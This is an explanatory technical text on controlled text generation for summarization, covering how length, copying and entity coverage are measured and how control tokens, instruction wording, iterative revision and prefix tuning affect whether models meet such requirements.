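# Controlling attributes of generated text with prompts and constrained reinforcement learning

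## The task and how length, copying and entity coverage are measured

Controlled text generation is the task of producing text that does a given job, such as summarizing an article, and also meets a requirement the user sets on the text itself. A user may want a summary that has at most fifty words, uses fresh wording, or covers one particular person. Each requirement concerns a control attribute, a property of the output that a program can measure. Researchers have mainly tried to meet such requirements by writing them into the model's input or by training the model with penalties for outputs that violate them. Both approaches depend on measurement, because researchers must turn "short" or "in its own words" into a number before they can penalize violations or count them.

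### Language models and two ways of training them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and it predicts them one at a time, each from the ones before. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the probability of a whole text is then the product of these single predictions. For a text y that follows an input x:

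P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The input x is the prompt and the output y is the completion. In summarization, the prompt contains the article, often with an instruction. To generate text, the model predicts a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the output. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the two usual ways of picking a token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Under sampling, the same prompt can yield a summary of 40 words on one run and 60 on the next, so a length requirement has to hold across the range of lengths the model produces for an article.

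Training usually begins with articles paired with human-written reference summaries. Researchers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the reference tokens as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood training. In practice, they minimize a loss, the sum of −log p over the reference tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

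That sum does not depend on any complete summary the model generates. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, identify two consequences. The model continues from the reference's words during training but from its own words in use, so errors accumulate. An article also has many valid summaries, with different phrasings and sentence orders, but the loss credits only the one in the dataset. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) adds that the likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. Chan, Wang and King, in *Controllable Summarization with Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021), note that maximum likelihood training also does not explicitly discourage the model from breaking a user's requirements. If the user asks for at most 37 words and the model writes 45, no term in the loss penalizes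 the eight extra words.

Reinforcement learning scores whole outputs instead. The model is treated as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action in a given state. The action is the next token, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. When the output ends, a function gives it a reward, a single number for its quality. Training raises the expected reward, the average over the outputs that the policy would sample. The reward can be any score that a program can compute. Much summarization work uses ROUGE, a family of scores for overlap with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Chan and colleagues preferred BERTScore, which compares words through vectors computed from their context, so a paraphrase can also score well.

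The procedure of Paulus and colleagues shows how a score for a finished text can change single predictions. For each article the model produces one summary by sampling and one greedily, and a program gives both a reward r. The loss is:

(r(greedy) − r(sampled)) × Σ log p(sampled token)

Suppose the sampled summary scores 0.45 and the greedy one 0.40. The first factor is −0.05, and reducing the loss makes the sampled summary more probable. If the sampled summary scored 0.30 instead, the factor would be +0.10, and reducing the loss would make that summary less probable. This procedure can train on word counts and overlap scores even though they can't be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters. Its drawback is that the same factor multiplies every token in the sample, including those that contributed nothing to the score. On news articles, the method raised ROUGE-1 from 38.30 under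 maximum likelihood to 41.16, although Paulus and colleagues warn that such a score can rise without any gain in readability.

### The task and its test bed

Chan and colleagues define the task as generating a summary of a given document that satisfies a requirement on an attribute. The output must still work as a summary, since a single word would meet any upper limit on length, and an article's opening paragraph would meet any requirement for close copying, whatever it leaves out. Experiments therefore report at least two figures, one for how well the outputs meet the requirement and one for how good they are as summaries. The simplest measure of how well they meet the requirement is the compliance rate, the share of outputs that do so.

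Summarization became the test bed partly because readers want this kind of control. Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017), in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, describe readers who might want a five-word headline or a full paragraph, depending on how much time they have, and a sports fan who wants to read about a favorite player. Chan and colleagues mention advertisements with word limits and teachers who want to demonstrate paraphrase. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, say that summaries of legal documents should copy more of the source, because the original wording matters.

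The other reason is that large collections of articles with human summaries already exist, and a program can measure each summary's length and copy rate and find the names in it. Researchers can therefore label each training article with these properties of its reference summary and treat the labels as a user's request. Urlana, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Text Summarization*, surveyed 61 papers on the subject and found that about 57% of the studies used either CNN/DailyMail or the DUC collections.

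Three datasets recur in the experiments. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights that the two outlets published alongside them, and has 287,113 training, 13,368 validation and 11,490 test examples. Newsroom has 1.3 million articles from 38 publishers, with short summaries that authors and editors wrote for search engines and social media. DUC-2002, from a series of evaluation conferences, has only 567 documents, each with two long reference summaries that average 113 words. Chan and colleagues used DUC-2002 only for testing. They also made a subset of Newsroom, which they call Newsroom-b, from articles in the Washington Post, the Guardian and the New York Times.

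Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MACSUM*, object to taking labels from existing summaries because nobody wrote those summaries to match requested attributes, and because each article has just one, so the data never contain a short and a long summary of the same text. They hired annotators to write 8,333 summaries of 1,353 news articles and meeting transcripts to match specific combinations of labels, such as highly extractive, highly specific and about a "blood moon". Later studies adopted two error measures from *MACSUM*.

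### Length

Studies count different units to measure length, so their figures are comparable only when the units match. The MACSum measure uses tokens, while *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of length instructions, counts words in English and characters in Chinese.

A length requirement can be a range. Fan and colleagues divided summary lengths into bins, each containing roughly the same number of training documents, and let the user pick a bin. Chan and colleagues used ten bins. One might run from 33 to 37 words. They measure compliance with a requested range by the "bin %", the share of outputs that fall into the requested bin.

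The bins hold equal numbers of documents but differ in width. In the DUC-2002 tests, the lowest bin covers everything up to 33 words, so a model can reach it by writing very little, while a middle bin may leave a margin of only a few words. The bin % also does not reflect the size of a miss. If the request is 33 to 37 words, summaries of 38 and 90 words each count as one failure. Chan and colleagues also count the bins between request and output and divide by the total number of bins, which partly captures the size of the miss. An output in bin 7 after a request for bin 4 is three bins off and scores 0.3.

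When the user names an exact number, the natural measure is relative deviation:

d = (actual length − requested length) / requested length

If a prompt requests 100 words, a 120-word summary has a deviation of +0.20 and an 80-word summary has one of −0.20. These average to zero even though both summaries miss the target. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.20. LIFEBENCH also converts each deviation d into a score between 0 and 100, using 100·e^(5d) for texts that are too short and 100·e^(−2d) for texts that are too long. The 80-word summary then scores 36.8 and the 120-word summary 67.0. Short texts are penalized more on the assumption that users can delete surplus text more easily than they can supply what is missing. This weighting would be wrong for an advertisement with a hard limit, but the benchmark covers such cases separately, as "at most" and "at least" requirements. If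 the requirement is "at most 100 words", only the 80-word summary complies.

A third convention, used by Ryu and colleagues, measures a summary's length as a percentage of the source, so 60 words for a 600-word article is 10%. They accept any output within five percentage points of the target. This is generous for short summaries, since with a target of 7.5%, anything from 15 to 75 words is acceptable for the same article. They adopted numerical targets because labels such as "short" were vague. In the MACSum news summaries, those labeled "short" ranged from 0.7% to 15.0% of the source, and those labeled "normal" from 0.5% to 48.6%. A model trained on these examples gets little information about where one label ends and the other begins.

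None of these numbers depends on what the text means. A 35-word text falls within the range of 33 to 37 words even if it stops mid-sentence or says the same thing three times.

### Copying

Computing a copy rate requires a rule for what counts as copied. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) uses a program that reads the summary from left to right. At each word, it searches the source for the longest unbroken run of words that matches the summary from that word onward. It marks the run as an extractive fragment and continues from the first word after it. If the source does not contain the word, the program marks it as new and moves to the next one. A fragment can be a single shared word, even "the".

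Two measures follow from the fragments. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in some fragment. Extractive fragment density gives more weight to long fragments by squaring their lengths:

density = (1 / summary length) × Σ (fragment length)²

Each word in the summary is given the length of the fragment it belongs to, or zero if it is new, and density is the average of these values. Fragment lengths are squared because a six-word fragment contributes six for each of its six words, or 36 in total.

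Chan and colleagues let users choose among three bins of density. Above 3.3 a summary has low abstractiveness, which is to say a high copy rate. From 1.3 to 3.3 it is medium, and at 1.3 or below it is highly abstractive. The reference summaries in the datasets fill these bins very unevenly:

| Density of the summary | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Newsroom-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.3 (bin 1) | 37.88% | 45.92% | 33.94% |
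| Above 1.3, up to 3.3 (bin 2) | 57.56% | 25.96% | 37.54% |
| At most 1.3 (bin 3) | 4.56% | 28.12% | 28.52% |

A model trained on CNN/DailyMail hence sees few examples of highly abstractive writing. That is why Chan and colleagues assembled the more balanced Newsroom-b.

For example, the source might be "Heavy rain closed the coastal road on Monday and officials expect repairs to take weeks", and the summary "Heavy rain closed the coastal road where authorities expect repairs". The summary has ten words. The first six form one fragment, "where" and "authorities" are new, and "expect repairs" is a fragment of two. Density is (6² + 2²) / 10 = 4.0, which puts the summary in the bin for close copying.

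Replacing the fourth word, "the", with "a" breaks the long fragment into "heavy rain closed" and "coastal road". The fragments now have lengths of 3, 2 and 2, so density is (9 + 4 + 4) / 10 = 1.7. This one-word change moves the summary to the middle bin with almost no change in meaning. In a real news story, "a" would occur elsewhere in the text and count as a fragment of length 1, which would raise the density to 1.8 but leave the summary in the same bin.

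Other studies measure copying differently. The MACSum measure computes the share of adjacent word pairs in the summary that also occur in the source, does the same for triples, and averages the two shares. These shares are the precision scores of ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 against the source. In the example, 6 of 9 pairs and 4 of 8 triples match before the edit, and 4 of 9 pairs and 1 of 8 triples after it. *Multi-News* (2019), which introduced a dataset of summaries of several articles at once, instead reports the percentage of word sequences that do not appear in the input. Ryu and colleagues use the share of words reused from the source.

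| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive fragment density | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Mean share of matching pairs and triples | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Share of reused words | 80% | 70% |

How much a model can gain from a trivial edit depends on the measure. Density and the overlap of pairs and triples both fall by about half, because they depend on unbroken sequences. The share of reused words changes by ten points, or not at all if "a" occurs elsewhere in the article. This share is more stable, but it separates levels of copying less clearly because ordinary summaries already reuse most of their words. In the MACSum news data, the average share is 85.2% for summaries labeled "normal", 90.0% for "high" and 99.7% for "full", a range of less than fifteen points.

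The density formula has two other odd consequences. Density grows with the length of the copied text, so a fully copied 12-word sentence scores 12 and a fully copied 40-word passage scores 40. Density also depends more on word order than on vocabulary. If a summary takes every word from the source but never two in a row in their original order, each fragment has length one and density is exactly 1.0, which puts the summary in the most abstractive bin even though it contains no new words.

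A summary made entirely of quoted phrases can still fall short of full overlap in word pairs and triples, because joining phrases from different places creates new pairs and triples at each join. Annotators instructed to write fully extractive news summaries averaged only 0.61, compared with 0.46 for "high" and 0.27 for "normal".

Abstraction ordinarily means restating several particulars as something more general. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that novelty of wording is only a proxy for this. Replacing a word with a synonym, for example, raises novelty without generalizing anything. None of the measures assesses whether the new wording is true to the source or whether the copied wording was worth copying.

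### Entity coverage

When the user asks for text about a person, a place or an organization, the simplest test is whether the name occurs in the output. Chan and colleagues call the share of requested entities that occur "appear %". In their main tests, the requested entities are the names found in both the reference summary and the first 400 words of the article. Checking for a name requires no judgment and leaves little room for error, but a name can occur without any of the information the user wanted.

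Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, found that a summarizer can mention many entities but miss many of the central ones. One of the strongest summarizers at the time mentioned 4.90 entities per summary, compared with 6.00 in human references. It mentioned only 2.57 of the entities that the references treated as central, compared with 4.90 in the references themselves. Eyal and colleagues proposed testing a summary by whether a question-answering model could answer questions from it. Chan and colleagues adapted this idea into their QA-F1 score.

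The paper's example starts with the reference sentence "Arsenal beat Chelsea 3-1 yesterday". A program removes each name in turn to make two fill-in-the-blank questions, "____ beat Chelsea 3-1 yesterday" and "Arsenal beat ____ 3-1 yesterday". The question-answering model then fills each blank with words from the generated summary, without seeing the article. If the summary is "Arsenal won 3-1 against Chelsea", a competent model fills both blanks correctly. If it is "Chelsea beat Arsenal 3-1", appear % is 100 because both names appear, but both answers are wrong. If it is "Arsenal and Chelsea are London clubs", both names still appear, but the model should find no answer.

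F1 gives partial credit for partly correct answers. It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the extracted words that are right and recall is the share of the right words that the model extracted. If the model answers "Ramsey" and the reference answer is "Aaron Ramsey", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Errors by the question-answering model affect this kind of measure, so a summary can lose points even when it contains the answers. Human reference summaries contain every answer by construction, but they scored only 85.5% with the model that Eyal and colleagues used. Chan and colleagues trained their own model to leave the blank empty when a poor summary does not support an answer. Of the 349,653 training examples, 109,815 had no correct answer. Some of these paired a question with irrelevant sentences from the article, and others used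 sentences that repeated a name.

The questions also limit what the score can detect. Because they come from one human summary, a generated summary gets no credit for true and useful facts about the requested person that the human writer left out. The questions ask only for names. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) notes that the model of Eyal and colleagues can predict nothing else, and that its scores agree better with human judgment where summaries contain enough names. Eyal and colleagues had found about six names per summary in CNN/DailyMail but 0.87 in a collection from a 2011 evaluation, and they restricted their comparison with human judgment to the 204 documents on investigations and trials, where names are more frequent. On those documents, their score had a correlation of 0.608 with one manual measure of content, slightly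 above 0.590 for ROUGE-1, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

If a user requests an entity that the reference summary omits, Chan and colleagues build the questions from the article sentences that mention the entity. They point out that summaries that copy those sentences match the questions' wording and so score higher than summaries that paraphrase. *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization* (2021) takes its questions from the reference summary, but treats the answer that the question-answering model finds in the source as correct, to capture whether the summary is faithful to the document.

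Topic requests raise the opposite difficulty, because a text can cover a topic without naming it. The MACSum measure is the share of topic keywords that occur in the summary. One of its test cases calls for a summary on "education". The annotator's summary describes the reopening of the University of Mosul and girls attending school, but scores zero because it doesn't contain the word. A model's summary used the word and got full marks, though Zhang, Liu and colleagues judged it poorly structured. Ryu and colleagues instead use vectors to compute the similarity between the topic word and each word of the summary, then average the results, so words like "school" and "university" raise the score. The human summaries in the news data score between 74.8 and 88.8 on this scale, but Ryu and colleagues set the pass mark at 74.0, so an output can pass with a lower topic score than every human summary.

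### Distance from a human summary

Some studies compare the output with a human summary written to the same request. Zhang, Liu and colleagues define the Control Error Rate for any attribute with a numerical measure f:

error rate = |f(output) − f(reference)| / f(reference)

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the annotator wrote 40 words for a "short" summary and the model writes 50, the error rate is 10 / 40 = 0.25. A 30-word output has the same error rate because the formula uses the absolute difference. The formula also treats one annotator's length as the target, so the 50-word summary counts as an error even though both lengths may suit the request "short".

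Because the error rate is divided by the reference value, a small reference value can make it very large. If the reference has a copying score of 0.10 and the output has 0.40, the error rate is 3.0. If the two scores are swapped, it is 0.75. Zhang, Liu and colleagues caution against comparing error rates across datasets because their scales differ. Without any control signal, the same kind of model had a copying error rate of 1.177 on news and 0.544 on meetings.

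Their other measure, Control Correlation, asks whether the output changes when the request does. The same source goes through the model with two different labels, and the change in the attribute is divided by the distance between the labels:

correlation = (f(output for label 1) − f(output for label 2)) / distance(label 1, label 2)

The distance between labels is signed: the length labels are short, normal and long, so the distance from short to long is −2. Human news summaries in the test set average 34.30 tokens for short and 95.35 for long, which gives (34.30 − 95.35) / (−2) = 30.5, or about 30 tokens per step. Despite its name, the measure is therefore a slope in the units of the attribute, not a coefficient between −1 and 1. A model that ignores the label scores zero, and one that writes more when asked for less scores below zero. The best score is the human one, so a model that averages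 20 tokens for short and 200 for long, which scores 90, reacts too strongly to the label.

The slope measures how much length changes between settings, not the lengths themselves. A model that writes 134 tokens for short and 195 for long has the same slope as the annotators, 30.5, but all its short summaries are far too long. The error rate would show this problem, which is a good reason to report both.

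Ryu and colleagues argue that even together, the two measures don't show whether the model can eventually deliver what the user requests. They therefore count failures, the share of cases in which the output still misses the target after twenty attempts. Two models with the same average error can fail at very different rates. Suppose one model misses the requested length by 25% every time, and another is exact in three cases out of four and off by 100% in the fourth. Both have an average error of 0.25, but with a tolerance of 10%, the first has a compliance rate of zero and the second 75%.

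## Hard prompts: stating the requirement in words or control tokens

A hard prompt states the requirement in the model's input, in a form people can read. Today it is usually an instruction, such as "summarize this in 50 words". Earlier summarization models could not follow instructions, so researchers gave them control tokens, special symbols that each stand for one setting.

### Control tokens

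Fan and colleagues built a summarizer of this kind in 2017. They added one symbol to the model's vocabulary for each of their length bins. They started each training article with the symbol for its summary's bin, so an article with a 35-word summary might begin with the symbol for 33 to 37 words. They trained the model by maximum likelihood to predict the summary from the symbol and the article. When the model is in use, there is no reference summary, and the user chooses the symbol.

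The model learns what the length symbol means because the symbol makes the summary easier to predict. After 35 words, the next token could be another word or the marker that ends the output, and the article alone gives little indication of which. The symbol helps predict which comes next, so using it lowers the model's loss.

For entities, Fan and colleagues replaced each name in an article and its summary with a numbered placeholder such as "@entity3", and put the placeholder for the requested entity in front of the article. A model trained on placeholders can handle names absent from its training data. During training, they requested an entity that the reference summary mentioned but an uncontrolled model had left out, because the model could often ignore a request for a name it would have mentioned anyway. A third set of symbols stood for the publication whose style the summary should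 follow.

*Controllable Abstractive Summarization* simulated a user's preferences by taking the control settings from the reference summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, the right length symbol raised ROUGE-1 from 37.73 to 39.16, the entity symbol raised it to 38.17, and all three kinds of symbol together raised it to 39.61. The model clearly used the symbols, but ROUGE does not measure whether a summary follows the requested settings. Part of the gain from the length symbol arises because ROUGE heavily penalizes summaries of the wrong length.

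The symbols do not change the loss, which still has no term for violations. Suppose the user requests 33 to 37 words and the reference ends after 35. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.6 at that point, the marker adds 0.51 to the loss, and when sampling, the model would continue 40% of the time. It might then stop two words later, still within the range, or fifty words later, far outside it. The loss is the same in both cases because it is computed only on the reference's tokens.

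The training data also contains no violations, because each symbol is derived from the summary it accompanies. But users can request settings that are rare in the data, such as highly abstractive summaries for CNN/DailyMail articles. Chan and colleagues later added explicit penalties for violations.

### Asking for a length in ordinary words

Instruction-following models need no bins and no special training for each attribute. The user can ask for exactly 120 words, or at most 120, and the model has to interpret the request. But it still generates one token at a time and has to reach the right word count with no external counter.

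LIFEBENCH, published by Zhang and colleagues in May 2025, tested how well 26 older models followed length requirements. Its 10,800 requests combined 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three types of requirement: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". For exact lengths, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, missing the target by 13% on average and scoring 75.4 out of 100. Twenty-three models scored below 60, the score for a text that is 10% too short or 26% too long.

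Scores were much higher for "at most", where 19 models exceeded 90. A high score there is weak evidence of control, because very short texts also satisfy an upper limit. GPT-4o scored 97.0 for "at most", 72.6 for "at least" and 49.1 for exact lengths, as one would expect from a model that often writes too little.

Zhang and colleagues found that models misjudge how many words they have written, and suggested that this contributes to the failures. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can partly compensate by working out the length in those steps. The average score fell by 13.6 points as the input grew from 1,000 to 8,000 words.

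How well a model follows a length request also depends on the unit used. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, asked a small model, Llama 3 8B, to summarize 19,299 video transcripts at various lengths. It produced the right number of sentences in 99.2% of cases when they asked for one and in 84.6% when they asked for eight. For word counts, they accepted small deviations, and the model complied 79.7% of the time for 50 words, 84.0% for 100 and 26.8% for 200, where its summaries averaged 170 words. When they asked for 50 tokens, the model wrote 136 on average and complied 0.8% of the time. Adjectives gave only loose control. Summaries requested as "short" averaged 127 words and those requested as "brief" averaged 136, compared with 162 when the prompt did not mention length.

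Some of these errors are regular enough to correct in the prompt. Retkowski and Waibel converted a limit of 150 characters into a request for about 24 words, using the average word length in the model's summaries, and compliance rose from 7.0% to 52.1%. They also fitted a formula to the model's usual errors and used it to adjust the requested word count. Requesting about 250 words to get 200 raised compliance from 26.8% to 49.5%. But compliance fell from 84.0% to 61.7% when they requested about 113 words to get 100, because the model had already been close to that target. Such a correction is safe only where the bias is large, and it has to be fitted to each model.

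Models from 2026 handle some length requests reliably. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked seven models to write critiques of images within a stated word range. GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B complied every time, while three older and weaker models complied less than half the time. When the range was 50 to 150 words, the models' average lengths were near or slightly above 150 words, while human critiques averaged 54. A user who wants about 54 words therefore needs to state a narrower range.

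Exact targets are harder to meet. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), three small commercial models missed the requested word count by 7% to 12% on average, even though the system let them retry when the length was wrong. The passages also had to match a requested reading difficulty, and only 21% to 32% did. The text was about two or three school grades too simple at the easiest levels and about nine to twelve grades too difficult at the hardest.

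The strongest models also differ widely in how well they keep to length limits on long texts. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, capped models' briefs at 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra kept all 50 of its briefs between 2,146 and 2,504 words. Without the cap it typically wrote about 7,100, so it clearly responded to the limit. Claude Fable 5.1 hit the cap in 39 of 50 briefs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30, with a typical length of 5,239 words.

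A length requirement is also harder to meet alongside many others. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, including a word-count range, a fixed first word and a list of words to use or avoid. At 80 rules, no model produced an essay that met them all. Even a model that met each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 80 in only 1.7% of essays.

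### How the wording changes compliance

Most of these tests use only one phrasing for each requirement. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested whether the phrasing affects the result. They wrote 100 short factual questions, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and expressed the length requirement in six ways. Thirteen models answered each version three times. A program then counted every space-separated item in the output, including headings and formatting marks, and accepted only the exact number.

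The main results cover eleven models. The study excluded two Gemini models because their recorded answers were only about three words long regardless of the target, possibly due to an extraction error in the researchers' software.

| Instruction | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
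| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

The last wording also produced larger misses. The average error was 2.96 words, compared with 0.71 for the plain request.

The double negative in the first row did no harm, so negative phrasing alone may not be the cause. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on nine models with two further positive wordings. The plain request achieved 54.9%, and a longer one ("Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words") achieved 48.2%. One that put the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") achieved 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Length and word order evidently matter too, but the wordings differ in several ways at once, so the experiment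 cannot separate the effects.

People understood the requests much more consistently than the models complied with them. All five annotators read both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as requests for exactly N words, but in a further test of the eleven models, compliance was 12.2 percentage points lower with the second wording than with the first.

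No single wording was worst for every model. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% on the plain request to 4.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0% with that wording, but to 24.0% with "Use no word count except N". Given the latter wording, GPT-5.5 answered one question that required five words with "Au", the chemical symbol for gold, although it had written a correct five-word sentence for the plain request.

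These figures probably understate what the newer models can do, because the study ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, and the LIFEBENCH results suggest that reasoning helps models follow length instructions. The comparison between wordings is more reliable than the absolute rates, because each model answered the same questions under the same settings.

The gap between positive and avoidance wordings is smaller when the requirement allows a range. When the requirement was 8 to 12 words, six models complied in 89.4% of cases with a positive wording and 80.6% with an avoidance wording. When the requirement was to use a given keyword exactly once, the gap was much larger, 77.4% against 44.3%, mostly because models left the word out altogether. Similarly, if a prompt asks for text about a named person, adding "do not mention her more than once" could lead a model to omit her. Which wording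 works best also depends on the task. In a test of whether the output was valid JSON, a data format with strict punctuation, the avoidance wording did best, though compliance was only 20.6%.

A program can also search for better wording. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a program edit how-to questions in up to four steps to get answers of fewer than 50 words, without telling the program the limit. With GPT-5 answering, undirected edits succeeded for 33% of questions, and edits guided by strategies learned from earlier attempts succeeded for 86%. The edits could add, remove or replace parts of the question, so some of the short answers may have been answers to narrower questions.

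### Copy rate, topic and level of detail

Prompted models follow requests about topic more readily than requests about how much to copy from the source. Roy and Mishra (2024), in *One Arrow, Many Targets*, tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on the MACSum news data. They first gave the models only the instruction, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the human summaries. The table shows average length in words for the three length labels and extractive fragment density for the three copying labels.

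| Model | Length: short / normal / long | Density: normal / high / full |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 46 / 104 / 196 | 3.1 / 3.0 / 6.5 |
| Mistral, prompt only | 173 / 210 / 263 | 4.8 / 5.2 / 4.8 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 54 / 143 / 264 | 42.8 / 50.8 / 119.0 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 37 / 64 / 92 | 3.0 / 3.0 / 2.5 |

In every row, length rises with the label. Density shows no such pattern in Mistral, and in the prompted Llama it changes only when the prompt requests full copying. After fine-tuning, Llama copied more but did not adjust the amount sensibly, copying very long passages even when the request was for a normal amount. Requests for more or less detail, which the study calls specificity, also had little reliable effect, even after fine-tuning. By comparison, the models followed topic requests reasonably well from the prompt alone.

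Roy and Mishra accordingly class length as an easy attribute, whereas Ryu and colleagues, who apply a different standard, class it as hard. Roy and Mishra looked mainly at whether length moved in the right direction, which it does with prompted Mistral, even though the model's "short" summaries are roughly five times as long as the human ones. Ryu and colleagues required a length close to a numerical target, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed in every case, even after twenty attempts. Models can usually make text longer or shorter on request, but they are much worse at producing a specific length.

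### Revising a draft

In 2024, Ryu and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a model to revise a summary that missed the target. The simplest returned the failed summary to the model with a request to correct it. The second added step-by-step instructions for measuring the attribute, such as the share of the summary's words that came from the article. The full method also asked the model to explain why the previous summary had failed before writing a new one. In all three, an external program measured each summary and determined whether to continue, up to a limit of twenty attempts.

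The table gives the share of news summaries that still missed the target at the end.

| Model and attribute | Plain retries | With measuring steps | With measuring steps and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, copying | 49.9% | 24.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, length | 49.4% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o, copying | 39.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, length | 69.8% | 64.9% | 0.0% |

Plain retries did little for GPT-4o. If its first summary had the wrong length, all the later ones did too. With the full method, it needed an average of 1.4 revisions to reach the required length and 2.9 to reach the required copy rate. Its summaries also scored higher for coherence and relevance than those from plain retries.

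However, how well the method works depends on the model and the source text. Phi-3-medium, a smaller model, still failed every length and copying request. On meeting transcripts, which are much longer than news articles, GPT-4o failed 17.3% of copying requests and 13.6% of length requests, including 44% of those for the longest summaries.

These results depend on measuring length outside the model, because a model that misjudges its own word count might stop too early or revise a summary that was already the right length. Retkowski and Waibel made fuller use of the measurement by giving the model precise feedback on length. One revision raised Llama 3 8B's compliance from 79.7% to 97.6% for 50-word targets and from 26.8% to 57.0% for 200-word targets. GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the revised summaries to the originals in 50.8% of comparisons, so the revisions did not noticeably reduce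 quality.

Revision is harder when a request covers several attributes, because correcting one can undo another. For instance, cutting a summary to length may remove its quoted phrases, and restoring them makes it longer. In a follow-up study, *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2025) first let the model decide which attributes to revise and in what order. The results were worse than with a single prompt. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average length error rose from 10.9 to 15.6 words on news articles and from 15.7 to 28.2 words on meeting transcripts.

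They then had a search program make the decisions. It starts from a summary written to satisfy all the requirements, prompts the model to revise one attribute at a time, and measures every result. It tries different orders of revision, revises an attribute again if a later change has disturbed it, and keeps the summary with the best overall score. The length error fell to 4.8 words on news and 7.6 on meetings. The error in copy rate on news fell from 8.0 percentage points to 4.5.

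Some of that improvement comes from producing many summaries and keeping the best. To isolate this effect, Ryu and colleagues ran a version that generated as many summaries but revised all the attributes together each time. On news, this version had a length error of 7.2 words and a copying error of 4.6 points. Revising one attribute at a time therefore helped with length but made almost no difference to copying.

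## Soft prompts: trained vectors, and how they compare with hard prompts

Two hard prompts with the same meaning can produce very different compliance rates, and no general rule predicts which will work better. Soft prompts avoid the need to choose words. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. With a soft prompt, researchers insert vectors directly and train their values to produce the desired kind of text. These vectors need not match those of any real word.

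### How prefix tuning works

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, introduced a version that adds trained vectors at every layer of the model. It works through attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token it can attend to, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values vᵢ. Leaving out a scaling constant:

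output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

A soft prefix supplies extra keys and values, as if there were additional tokens in front of the text. Suppose a token attends to two others, for which exp(q · k) is 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the prefix adds a key for which exp(q · k) is 4, the weights become 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, and half of the attention output now comes from the prefix. This happens in every layer, and the combined effect changes the probabilities of the next token. A prefix for short summaries could make the end marker more likely after thirty words.

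To train the prefix, Li and Liang froze the model's parameters. They ran each training input through the model together with the prefix and computed the usual maximum likelihood loss on the reference output. They then used gradient descent to adjust each number in the prefix in the direction that reduced the loss. Adjusting the prefix directly made training unstable, so they computed it from a smaller set of numbers with an auxiliary neural network, which they discarded after training. When examples were scarce, starting from the vectors of real words instead of random numbers also helped.

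Li and Liang trained one prefix for each task, such as summarizing news. For the MACSum experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one for each attribute value, such as "short" or "long". When the user requests several attributes, the system adds the prefixes number by number. If the prefix for "short" begins with 0.2 and −0.5 and the one for "highly extractive" with 0.1 and 0.3, the sum begins with 0.3 and −0.2. The sum takes up no more room than a single prefix, but "short" always contributes the same numbers, whatever other attributes the user requests.

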